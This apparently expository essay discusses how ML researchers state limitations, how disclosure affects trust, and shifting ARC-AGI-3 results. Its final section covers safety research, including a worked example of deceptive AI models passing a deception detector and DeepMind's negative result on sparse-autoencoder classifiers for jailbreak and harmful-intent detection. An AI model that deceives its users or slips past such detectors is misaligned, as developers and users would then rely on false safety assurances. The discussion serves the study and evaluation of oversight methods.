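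Describing future plans does more harm when the limitation is never stated. In 2025, the model found no limitation in the limitations sections of 90 papers, or 1.4%. The researchers read these sections and found that some only described plans, such as expanding "beyond A and B", which leaves readers to work out that the study covered only A and B. These papers satisfy a rule that requires only a heading, and their authors may believe they have been open.

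Some authors instead followed a limitation with what they had tried to do about it. They did this for 8.2% of the limitations followed by a non-limitation passage, only slightly more than the 6.3% expected by chance. The rate was about twice what chance would predict when the limitation was that test data might have leaked into training data, or that human judgements in the study were subjective. Both are familiar problems with known precautions, so authors may have had more to report.

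The study also found a scope limitation in 56.6% of papers written only by authors at large companies, compared with 63.6% of papers with no such authors. Scope was the only one of the 40 kinds of limitation for which the difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Company teams may be less forthcoming about scope, or they may have enough computing power to test more models and so have fewer scope limitations to report. The researchers identified large companies from the Forbes Global 2000, which ranks public companies, so the comparison provides little evidence about privately held AI developers.

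### Confessing, dismissing and reflecting

A count of limitations shows how often authors mention a problem but not whether they help the reader deal with it. *The art of limitations* (Lingard, 2015), an advice column for medical education researchers, describes three ways of writing a limitations section.

In the confessional style, authors list their study's flaws and in effect ask for forgiveness, assuming that reviewers will think better of them for noticing the flaws. In the dismissive style, they admit a problem and then declare it harmless, usually because they expect reviewers to use it against them. The team with the deception detector would be confessing if it wrote that it had tested only one AI system because of limited resources. It would be dismissing the problem if it added that it was still confident the detector would work on others.

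Lingard recommends a reflective style, in which authors explain how a choice in the study makes the findings uncertain and what readers should do about it. In one of her examples, researchers studying innovation among doctors had interviewed only academics, who value research highly, and said this might explain why research featured so strongly in the answers. If they had only confessed to the narrow sample, readers would have had to guess which finding it affected.

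Lingard admits that a reflective section takes more space and gives hostile reviewers more to attack. Ross and Bibler Zaidi (2019) are more optimistic. *Limited by our limitations* cites a 2001 study in which reviewers for medical-education journals said that how well authors took account of limitations was one of their main reasons for recommending a paper. However, reviewers' stated reasons may differ from their actual ones, and machine-learning reviewers may value different things.

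Ross and Bibler Zaidi complain that authors often name a limitation and go no further. They want four things in a full statement:

- what the limitation is and where in the study it arises
- what it does to the findings, including how likely and how large the effect is
- what other approaches the authors could have taken, and why they did not
- what they did to reduce the problem.

Applied to the detector, this makes a large difference. A vague statement might read:

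> Like any detector, ours may perform less well in some settings. Extending it to longer tasks is an interesting direction for future work.

A useful one might read:

> The detector works much less well on long tasks. In March 2026 we tested it on answers from one AI system. It caught 95% of 1,000 deceptive answers in short dialogues but only 60% of 1,000 in tasks of 20 to 50 steps, with the same rate of false alarms. We therefore claim only that it works on short dialogues. We do not know whether length causes the drop, because the long tasks also involved writing code. Training on long tasks might have helped, but we had too few labelled examples. Checking each step separately raised the detection rate to 68% but doubled the false alarms.

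(The new details are invented, as is the detector.) Both statements are true, but the vague one leaves out the measured drop and gives the impression that nobody has tried long tasks. Its readers cannot tell whether the detector misses slightly more lies in these tasks or eight times as many.

The useful statement gives the number of answers, so readers can work out that the 60% has a margin of error of about three points. With only ten answers, the margin would have been about 30 points, and the drop could have been luck. Readers whose tasks have ten steps can see that neither figure applies to them directly. Other researchers learn that checking each step separately brings more false alarms, which could save them from trying it or show them what to fix.

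The sentence about writing code may be the most useful one, because it shows that task length and the need to write code changed together. A reader should therefore not assume that the detector would work on long tasks without code, or on short tasks with it. Only the team is likely to know that both changed, because a reviewer would have to look through the tasks to notice.

The useful statement is about a hundred words long, over two-thirds of the median length of an entire limitations section. Describing three limitations this way would take at least twice the usual space. Ross and Bibler Zaidi would prefer authors to leave out minor limitations, and they see no point in listing weaknesses that most studies share.

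### Why "cannot" needs a date

The team dated its tests and said how many AI systems it had used. These details matter even more when researchers write about what AI systems in general cannot do, because such statements now go out of date quickly.

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple games without instructions, in which players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge had solved all 135 games, while the best AI model scored 0.37%. ARC Prize revised its paper in April and put the best launch score at 0.50%, achieved by a different model.

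That spring, a researcher would have had good evidence for writing that AI systems cannot work out an unfamiliar game. By late July the best score was 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test set-up, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% on a different set-up the same day.

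The two results come from the same model on the same benchmark, but with different harnesses, the software that passes information between the model and the game. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

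OpenAI had drawn attention to this in July. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official test, where the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with two settings that kept the reasoning and summarised older material. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the example of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the two settings, which suggests that it had failed earlier because it lost its reasoning between moves, rather than because it could not play the game.

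OpenAI had an interest in a higher score. But François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general settings of this kind if they were available to all customers and not designed for the benchmark. He thought it tolerable for companies to use different settings as long as they clearly reported the settings and the cost.

People often leave this information out when they repeat a score. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as if the new model were about 13 times better. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the figures came from different harnesses and that TNW's coverage had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%, a ratio of about eight.

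The scoring method is another condition to report. For each level of a game, ARC Prize divides the number of moves a person needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. A model that completes a level in ten times as many moves as a person therefore gets 1% for it. A score near zero can mean either that the model failed or that it succeeded using far more moves than a person needed.

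High scores need the same care. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game, using a harness that people had built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way.

A stated limitation is more useful when it gives the date, the test and the result, because later readers then know exactly what to test again. "In March 2026, the best model that ARC Prize tested scored 0.50% on its standard set-up, which penalises extra moves" is clumsier than "AI systems cannot work out unfamiliar games", but it is still true, while the general claim was wrong within months.

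### Underclaiming

Researchers underclaim when they say systems can do less than the evidence shows, for example by using an outdated failure to describe current systems. Samuel Bowman argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022) that language researchers, reacting to hype, often played down their field's successes and ended up making false claims about its limits.

He complained that authors cited failures of old models as though newer ones had the same weakness. He also objected to tests built from questions chosen because a model got them wrong. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and researchers keep only the ones it misses, it will score zero on their test. Such a test can help people build a better model, but the zero does not mean that the model usually fails.

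Bowman thought that researchers who deny that a system works lose credibility with people who can see it working, and then find it harder to warn them about real harms, such as biased screening of job applications. He also feared that this underclaiming would leave the field less prepared for much more capable systems.

His article appeared some months before ChatGPT, when many people still doubted that language models would amount to much. Later progress has strengthened his point about old evidence. Authors in 2022 were citing failures that were several years old, but now even a paper with recent evidence can be out of date when it first appears. Authors who described the then-best ARC-AGI-3 results in a paper submitted in May 2026 would present it in December, three months after the best standard score had passed 60%.

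Readers can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that newer models have fixed every reported failure. Opus 5, for example, did worse than its predecessor on one puzzle. An old failure also still matters to anyone using the old model. Repeating the test is the sensible way to find out whether a current system still fails.

Fear of underclaiming is no reason to leave limitations out, and authors can avoid both mistakes by naming what they tested. It is encouraging that more papers now mention the size of the models they used. The caveat "Our findings may not generalise to larger models" applies to a method's failures as well as its successes.

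Authors can underclaim about existing systems and overclaim about their own methods in the same paper. McGreivy and Hakim found machine-learning programs winning against weak baselines. Those comparisons in effect understated what standard methods could do, which made the machine-learning programs look better.

### Software that looks for limitations

Authors cannot write about limitations they have not noticed, so several researchers have tried to use language models to find limitations in papers. Extracting limitations that people have already stated and generating new ones are tasks of very different difficulty.

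Models are good at extracting stated limitations from papers. *BAGELS* (Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues, 2025) collected limitations from about 13,700 papers in language research, machine learning and biomedicine, and the weaknesses reviewers had raised for 2,802 of those papers. Three graduate students checked 100 extracted limitations against the sources, and each judged between 92 and 98 of them to be genuine extracts. An editor could use such a tool to spot a limitations section that contains only future plans.

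To test how well models can identify limitations, the researchers removed the limitations section from each paper and asked a model to list the paper's limitations. A second model then compared this list with what the authors and reviewers had written. On machine-learning papers, GPT-4o mini, a small model, matched 62% of the limitations authors had stated and 57% of the weaknesses reviewers had raised.

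In these figures, two statements match if they are merely similar in content or topic. Since 63% of language papers contain a scope limitation, a program could write "the study covered only certain models and languages" for every paper and score some matches without reading any of them. Al Azher and colleagues warn of this and note that models tend towards common complaints, such as a small sample. They also used the same model to extract limitations, generate them and judge the matches. Human annotators nearly always agreed with its judgements, but they assessed only whether two statements matched, not whether a limitation was real or important.

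*Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026) describes a later system that divides the work among copies of a model. One copy looks for weaknesses that a paper's authors mention in passing, another looks for flaws in the method, and a third acts as a reviewer. A fourth reads papers that the paper cites and later papers that cite it, and a final copy merges the lists. With GPT-4o mini, this system matched 65% of the combined points from authors and reviewers, compared with 49% for a single request to the same model.

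The researchers chose not to score the system on how many of its statements matched. They argue that no list of a paper's limitations is complete, so a statement that matches nothing may be a valid discovery. That is fair, but it means their main score doesn't penalise false alarms, so a longer list can score higher even if its statements are no better. If each statement has a 5% chance of matching any given point, a list of 10 will cover 40% of the points on average (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a list of 40 will cover 87%.

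One of their experiments shows this trade-off. When a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, revised its statements in response to criticism, the share that matched something authors or reviewers had said rose from 37% to 45%, but its coverage of known points fell from 66% to 54%. The remaining 55% of the revised statements could be discoveries or mistakes, and someone who knows each paper would have to check them.

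Comparing a tool's output with reviewers' comments comes closest to testing whether it finds what authors missed, but reviewers often raise points that authors have already admitted. A better measure would score a tool only on the weaknesses that reviewers raised and authors did not, which the main scores in these studies do not separate out. Researchers could set a harder test with papers in which somebody later found a serious error. They would give a tool only the original text, then count how often it found the error and how many false alarms it raised on papers that have held up. The models in both studies are now old, and current ones might do much better.

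A tool that reads only the paper can't report the detector's 60% if the team left it out, but it might raise the question of whether the team tested long tasks, as a good reviewer would. The copy that reads related papers is more likely to find weaknesses the authors hadn't thought of, because other researchers may have run into them since. It would help less before publication, when no later papers exist and the authors could still change the experiment.

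## How admitting limits affects readers' trust

A reader who learns that the deception detector catches only 60% of deceptive answers in long tasks should trust it less for those tasks. Although the team may regret losing that trust, admitting a limitation can help readers by lowering their trust, provided that it lowers trust in the right thing and by roughly the right amount.

### Trust and trustworthiness

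In *How to trust intelligently*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013) argues that people should place trust where others deserve it and mistrust where they don't, rather than pursue the popular aim of building more trust in society. Trust is well placed if the other party is trustworthy, meaning reliable, competent and honest, in the matter concerned. In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she gives the example of people who trusted too much when they handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff.

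O'Neill ties trust to particular matters, so a reader can trust a team to report its scores honestly and trust its detector on short dialogues, but distrust it on long tasks. Trust is calibrated when a reader relies on a source as far as it deserves for a given claim. Suppose the detector catches 95% of deceptive answers in short dialogues and 60% in long tasks. One reader sees only the 95% and expects the same on long tasks, which is 35 points too high. A second reads both figures and believes them. A third, put off by the 60%, expects the detector to catch half of all deceptive answers everywhere, which is 45 points too low for short dialogues and 10 too low for long tasks. Disclosing the 60% lowered the trust of both the second and third readers, but only the second is well calibrated.

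Most experiments can't distinguish between these two readers because they record only whether trust rises or falls. Researchers usually ask people to rate a scientist's ability, benevolence and integrity, according to *‘Follow the science’*, an article on trust in experts during the coronavirus pandemic. People tend to rate scientists highest on competence and lowest on openness, so candour might improve their weakest rating. But such ratings measure how trustworthy somebody seems, and an untrustworthy person can still score highly.

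### How one admission can move trust in two directions

A reader can lose confidence in a claim and gain confidence in the people who made it. Suppose that half of all teams are scrupulous and half are careless, and that every team knows of one serious failure. Scrupulous teams report it 80% of the time and careless teams 20% of the time. The main result holds up in 90% of papers by scrupulous teams and 60% of papers by careless ones. A reader who knows these rates but has not yet seen whether a paper reports a failure gives its main result a 75% chance of holding up. Then:

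- If the paper reports a failure, the chance that the team is scrupulous rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance that the main result holds up becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 84%.
- If the paper reports none, the chance that the team is scrupulous falls to 20%, and the chance that the main result holds up falls to 66%.

The detector team could benefit in this way, since poor performance on long tasks is no reason to doubt the 95% on short dialogues. But an admission that bears on the main result can make readers trust that result less, even as they think better of the team. For example, if a team admits to using a single random seed, and single-seed results hold up only four-fifths as often as others, the 84% falls to 67%.

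The calculation also assumes that careless teams do not have more failures to report. Some participants in the REAL ML interviews regarded every limitation as a sign of poor work. Readers who share that view will take an admission as evidence of carelessness.

Disclosure is more convincing when it would harm an untrustworthy source. The BBC essay *A Point of View* gives the example of a shop that takes back unwanted purchases, no questions asked. Customers trust the shop because the promise would be expensive if its goods were bad. Simply publishing information builds less trust, since many people will not find it or will not know whether to believe it. A team that releases its code and its failed test cases takes a risk like the shop's, because anyone can check whether it has described the failures fairly.

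### Error ranges and vague warnings

The most thorough experiments on admitted uncertainty concern official statistics. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues showed 1,122 people a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The third saw the estimate with a statement that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

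On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 without mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning. The small drop for the range could have been due to chance. The warning also slightly reduced trust in the people who wrote the report, from 4.55 to 4.19, while the range left it unchanged.

Three more online experiments gave broadly similar results. Across all four, the range lowered average trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure called Cohen's d), and the verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. A randomly chosen person who read the bare estimate would trust the number more than a randomly chosen person who read the warning about 65% of the time. For the range, the figure would be 54%, close to the 50% expected if it had no effect.

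Van der Bles and colleagues also ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, where about 1,500 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw a rate of 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1% noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. The participants had chosen to take part and already thought well of the statisticians. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) ran a survey experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They found that giving a range may slightly lower trust in the number but has no effect on trust in its source.

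The fall in trust may be reasonable. As van der Bles and colleagues point out, people who had never considered that an unemployment figure might be uncertain have learned something. But one of their experiments, with 877 participants, gives reason to doubt that readers adjust by the right amount. They halved or doubled the width of the range, and replaced "somewhat higher or lower" with "slightly" or "a lot". These changes hardly affected how uncertain readers thought the number was, though a well-calibrated reader would have reacted more strongly to the wider range. Participants may not have known whether a range of 142,000 people was wide or narrow for such a figure, which suggests that authors should say how much a stated margin matters.

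Stating uncertainty did not significantly raise trust in the number or its source in any of the experiments. But opposite reactions can produce an average effect close to zero. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies of environmental risk in which 25% to 49% of participants saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

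### Gaps in knowledge and disagreements among experts

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, compared 48 experiments across four kinds of uncertainty: rough measurements, missing knowledge, disagreement among experts, and the fact that science is never final. Most of the harmful effects, such as lower credibility, came from experiments in which participants read about scientists disagreeing, and disagreement never had a positive effect. Error ranges and probabilities had either positive effects or no effect.

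The second finding seems to conflict with the small drop in trust that van der Bles and colleagues measured, probably because most single experiments are too small to detect an effect of 0.15. Researchers would need about 700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, so a review of smaller studies could record null results even where trust fell slightly.

Few statements in a limitations section fit either of the well-studied kinds of uncertainty, error ranges and disagreements. The spread of scores across seeds is like an error range, and a published dispute between two laboratories is a disagreement, but "We tested the method only on English" describes a gap in the evidence. Van der Bles and colleagues call doubts about the quality of the underlying evidence indirect uncertainty, and they left its effects for later research. Studies across the field are also hard to compare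 because researchers measure uncertainty in so many ways. The scoping review *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) found 68 measures in 58 studies.

### Humble scientists and stated limitations

Two lines of research bear more closely on limitations sections. One concerns intellectual humility, the awareness that one's knowledge may be limited or wrong. In experiments by Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (*The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, 2025), participants read about a fictional scientist. A colleague described her to some participants as not afraid to admit when she didn't yet know something, and to others as not afraid to assert what she knew.

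In an experiment with 317 people and an article about long COVID, participants rated a scientist described as humble 6.43 out of 7 for trustworthiness, compared with 5.62 for one described as assertive. A scientist described in neither way scored 6.17, not significantly different from the humble one, so most of the gap came from lower trust in the assertive scientist. Another experiment, on a psychologist's work, found a clearer advantage for the humble description over the neutral one, 6.46 to 5.98.

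Because these participants had learned about the scientist's character rather than the limits of her study, Koetke and colleagues ran a further experiment. In it, 679 people, chosen to match the US census, read an interview with a psychologist about taking a break from social media. The psychologist described limits of the methods in one version, described limits of the results in another, and showed personal humility in a third, for instance by updating beliefs. A fourth version was neutral.

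People believed the research less when they had read about its limits. Average belief on a seven-point scale was 5.39 after the neutral interview, 5.02 after the one with limits of the methods and 4.89 after the one with limits of the results. The scientist's personal humility made no difference to belief. Trust in the scientist was slightly higher in the three other versions than in the neutral one, and highest with limits of the results (6.28, compared with 6.05), but the overall difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Trust had little room to rise because the averages were already above six out of seven.

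One would expect this pattern if readers judged the claim separately from the person making it. Koetke and colleagues call the lower belief a backfire, which it would be if the original belief had been justified. But the experiment had no independent measure of how much belief the research deserved, so participants may have corrected an exaggerated belief or overreacted.

The other line of research concerns news about cancer, which usually omits a study's limitations. Jensen (2007), in *Simplifying Science*, called this practice streamlining and asked how it affects the credibility of scientists and journalists. In an experiment he published in 2008, 601 participants found both groups more trustworthy when articles mentioned limitations, and when the scientists responsible for the research raised them. Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues later tested four news stories on 1,082 participants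 in *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*, and found that people were less fatalistic about cancer after reading articles that mentioned limitations. These results are more encouraging than those for unemployment figures, perhaps because readers who have seen many cancer breakthroughs come to nothing are glad of a caveat, while few people expect one beside an official statistic.

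### Scientists who admit that they were wrong

Authors who report their own failures may worry more about their reputation than about the result. In *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) asked 4,786 US adults to judge an imaginary Researcher X, who had published an interesting result, and to judge X again after learning what happened next.

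When researchers repeated their own study, failed to get the same result and published the failure, people thought the original result less likely to be true. But people's opinion of the researchers' ability rose by 0.26 standard deviations, and of their ethics by 0.44. Researchers gained about as much for ability, but less for ethics, when someone else successfully repeated their study. If they dismissed the failure, ratings of their ability fell by 0.34 and of their ethics by 0.29. Researchers who moved on to other questions without any follow-up were rated worst.

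The effects in these experiments can be put on the same scale, although each team asked different questions.

| What readers learned | Belief in the claim | Opinion of the source |
|---|---|---|
| A number has an error range (van der Bles and colleagues) | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A number "could be higher or lower" (van der Bles and colleagues) | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| The study's methods have limits (Koetke and colleagues) | −0.36 | +0.12, not significant |
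| The study's results have limits (Koetke and colleagues) | −0.49 | +0.31, but no significant effect overall |
| The researcher published a failure to repeat the result (Ebersole and colleagues) | Lower | +0.26 for ability, +0.44 for ethics |

In every row, the source fares better than the claim. The source gains most where a researcher does something a dishonest person would avoid. But the participants in that study knew nothing else about X, whereas real researchers have colleagues, rivals and earlier papers.

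Ebersole and colleagues put the same questions to 313 psychology researchers, who gave similar answers. They also asked people to compare a scientist whose results are boring but certain with one whose results are exciting but uncertain. The surveyed researchers considered the first a better and more ethical scientist, but expected the second to be hired, kept on and celebrated. If they are right about hiring, candour could earn an author colleagues' respect and still harm their career.

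*The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (Fetterman and Sassenberg, 2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that an independent laboratory had failed to repeat a well-known finding. Some imagined that the finding was their own, and others that it was a colleague's. On a five-point scale where higher scores mean a worse reputation, scientists expected others to rate them 2.87 if the finding was theirs, but they rated a colleague 2.24. A colleague who admitted the error scored 2.09, compared with 2.38 for one who stood by the finding.

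Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the reputational damage. That follows only if the participants described their own reactions accurately, and people may think they are more forgiving than they are. The colleague in the scenario also admitted an error that somebody else had already exposed, whereas an author who discloses a hidden weakness gives readers a reason for doubt that they might never have had.

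### Readers of machine-learning papers

The participants in these experiments were not reviewing machine-learning papers, so the findings apply only partly to reviewers. Members of the public reacted to uncertainty that may have been new to them. Reviewers already know that scores vary with the random seed and that few methods work in every language, so a routine scope limitation should surprise them less. A measured failure, such as the detector's 60%, would be new to an expert too. Experts should therefore react less than the public to general caveats and about as strongly to specific ones, though the only support here for this prediction is weak. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a few small focus groups in which an error range confused less-educated women and reduced their trust in a figure on breast-cancer screening, while more-educated women accepted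 the range more readily.

Reviewers also have a different task. They have to decide whether to accept a paper, and at NeurIPS they do so without knowing who wrote it. If a disclosed limitation makes them less confident in the result, it can hurt the paper immediately, while any added respect for the authors can do little for them until the paper appears under their names. Both effects could be real, in which case disclosing a limitation lowers a paper's chances in review but benefits its author years later, when readers have learned to rely on that author's work.

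The findings about the public apply more directly to journalists, officials and customers who read about AI without the training to check the claims. But even these readers may react differently to a company describing its own product than to a civil servant describing unemployment.

### John's argument against openness

If an audience misunderstands how science works, openness could make its trust less well placed. Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. His argument about openness runs roughly as follows:

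1. Most people cannot check scientific claims, so they learn from science by deferring to its institutions.
2. They defer only if the institutions seem to work as they think good science should.
3. Many of them have a false picture of good science. They may imagine, for example, that proper scientists never make debatable choices.
4. When they see how science really works, they notice that it does not match this picture and conclude that something has gone wrong.
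5. They then reject claims that are true and well supported.

If this is right, openness can destroy well-placed trust. John extends the argument to sincerity and honesty, pointing out that people often learn from institutions rather than from individual scientists, and that virtues in an individual are not necessarily virtues in an institution.

John's argument is stronger than a plea for good publicity, because he accepts O'Neill's aim and disputes only the means. The third premise has some support even within machine learning, where some researchers treat limitations as signs of bad work although all research has them. The fourth and fifth premises are predictions about behaviour. Van der Bles and colleagues found that the public reacted calmly to error ranges, but people learn little from a range about how scientists work, so these experiments do not refute John. Koetke's participants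 did believe a study less after reading about its limitations, and it is not known whether they were wrong to do so.

Published replies mostly attack the attitude behind the argument. Moore (2018) recalls a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer said they would not tell the patient, partly because of unsubstantiated fears of suicide. He uses it to show that experts often distrust lay people, and considers John's position in that light. The comparison is a useful warning, since an expert who expects the public to overreact may never find out whether it would. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, likewise rejects the position as paternalistic, because it would permit experts to lie or withhold information to keep the public's trust. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, argues that John's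 case is weak once one considers science journalism. Journalism is one of the main ways people learn about science, and it is hard to see how journalists could do their work if the scientists they interviewed felt free to mislead them.

Another reply is that secrecy also destroys trust. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) argues that people lose trust when they suspect that institutions are withholding information for their own good. But this depends on people becoming suspicious, and the experiments on silence showed that many readers are not suspicious enough.

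The third premise can also change over time. *Lying increases trust in science* starts from a similar worry, that openness about good news raises trust and openness about bad news lowers it, so an institution that wanted only trust would do best to lie. The article calls this paradox troubling and recommends teaching people that science is fallible. The paradox is less serious if the aim is well-placed trust, because bad news should lower trust in whatever it concerns. Hiding limitations would also undermine that teaching, because people who never see any will go on thinking that good studies have none.

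John proposes that scientists should still avoid "wishful speaking", which means asserting something because one would like others to believe it. If a detector team left out the 60% so that customers would think the detector worked everywhere, it would break this rule as well as the ordinary one. John's argument applies best to a truthful caveat that laypeople would misread. Even then, the team could explain the caveat in a press release and keep it in the paper, where other researchers need it.

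### Selective quotation

Opponents of a piece of research may quote its limitations without its results. A critic could report that a deception detector "misses 40% of deceptive answers" and leave out that this happened only in long tasks. Even readers who understand science well would then trust the detector less than it deserves on short dialogues.

News coverage seems to distort research more often by omitting its limitations than by exaggerating them. Jensen and colleagues note that reports on cancer research, and on science generally, rarely include limitations. There is also some evidence that hostile readers do not seize on uncertainty unprompted. When van der Bles and colleagues gave 1,050 people an article on migration, those with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less than others did, but a stated margin of error did not widen the gap. The article was neutral, though,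 and a campaign that repeats one awkward sentence for months could have a different effect.

Keeping quiet about a weakness protects a team only if nobody else finds it. In one experiment, 880 adults read a news report in which either the scientists who had done a cancer study or an outsider pointed out its uncertainty. Participants were less fatalistic about preventing cancer, and less hostile to nutritional advice, when the scientists pointed it out. The experiment did not involve an opponent quoting out of context, but it suggests that a limitation does less harm when readers first hear of it from the authors. If a critic announces it instead, readers see a dispute between experts, the kind of uncertainty that Gustafson and Rice found most damaging.

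Authors can make a limitation harder to misquote by stating the failure and its scope in the same sentence. It is difficult to shorten "The detector caught 95% of deceptive answers in short dialogues and 60% in long tasks" without the cut being obvious. A vaguer statement, such as "Our detector may be unreliable in some settings", can easily be quoted against any use of the detector, including those where it works.

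## Safety research that reports what did not work

Users of a program that sorts photographs can see its mistakes, but when a deception detector misses a lie, its users see exactly what they would have seen if the AI system had been honest. They may therefore rely on the detector for a long time before they learn of its weakness. They may also use it to decide whether to release a system, which can affect people who will never read the paper.

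Suppose an AI developer wants to release a model for long tasks. Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model deceives its users in such tasks. The developer tests it once with the detector, and the model passes. Assume that the detector never flags an honest model and catches a deceptive one with probability s. The chance that the model is deceptive despite passing is then

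0.1 × (1 − s) / [0.1 × (1 − s) + 0.9]

If the paper had reported only the 95% from short dialogues, the developer would set s to 0.95 and calculate the chance that a model that passes is deceptive as 0.005 / 0.905, or about 0.6%. With the 60% that the team measured in long tasks, the chance is 0.04 / 0.94, or about 4.3%. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be deceptive, and the detector would pass 40 of them rather than the five the developer would have expected from the 95% figure.

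A developer that accepts a risk of up to 1% would release the model if it knew only the 95% detection rate, but would hold it back if it knew about the 60% rate. Three independent passes at the 60% rate would lower the risk to about 0.7%, but the developer would need different kinds of tests, because the same detector would probably miss the same model each time. The missing 60% figure would matter much less if deceptive models were very rare. With a prior chance of 0.1% instead of 10%, the risk after one pass would be about 0.04% even at the 60% rate.

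Safety researchers do sometimes publish figures like the 60%, even about methods in which they have invested heavily.

### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Many safety researchers hope to catch deception by examining what happens inside a language model instead of relying on its answers. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers that people cannot interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second program that learns to rebuild each list by adding a few patterns from a large set. Researchers hope that each pattern, called a latent, stands for something a person can recognise, such as a question or a threat.

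Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the latents against. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore reported a test on a practical task, which was to detect requests with harmful intent, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). They trained classifiers on about 4,000 examples, using latents from the model Gemma 2, then tested the classifiers on 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

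The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies the raw numbers by learned weights and adds the results. The team expected the latents to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental features of the training examples.

Instead, the linear probe did better on the unfamiliar requests, scoring 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that used a single latent did worse. Those that used five or more were nearly perfect on familiar requests but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

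The DeepMind team then checked whether its autoencoders had done poorly because they had not been trained on the model's own conversations. Training them further on conversations helped, but not enough. The team also reported that the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. It had used their latents to discover that only the harmless training examples contained questions, a difference that any classifier could have exploited. Removing such differences improved the data for the linear probe as well.

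The team did not think these results suited a paper, so it published them as research notes. It had done this before, in an informal update from Google DeepMind that mixed early findings with replications and negative results. This time it also announced that it would give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being. It said that the experiment alone would not have justified this decision, and that it had also considered other groups' failures with the method. It still expected the method to help people explore puzzling behaviour in models, and said it was hard to tell which flaws future versions could fix.

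The researchers added that they were no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have beaten the linear probe. Sam Marks, who had used sparse autoencoders in his own research, made this his main objection. He valued the experiment but argued that an autoencoder could split a model's activity perfectly into concepts and still not produce better classifiers. If so, the failure is weak evidence of how well the tool splits activity. He thought the failure should lower people's hopes for interpretability in general, since a linear probe used only to sort requests explains nothing about the model.

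Marks saw more promise in problems where nobody has the labelled examples that a linear probe needs. He and his colleagues had worked on a program that guesses people's occupations from their biographies and relies too much on their gender. They had used sparse autoencoders to reduce this reliance without any examples labelled by gender. But Marks acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words had since turned out to work well too, which made him less confident that sparse autoencoders would succeed on harder problems.

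A member of the DeepMind team replied that several other attempts to use the tool had failed, and that its few practical successes seemed contrived. Team members disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved. An editor of the forum where the post appeared recommended it, partly because it reported negative results and partly because its conclusions seemed proportionate to them. The authors' candour did not hurt them there, but they were not submitting a paper for acceptance.

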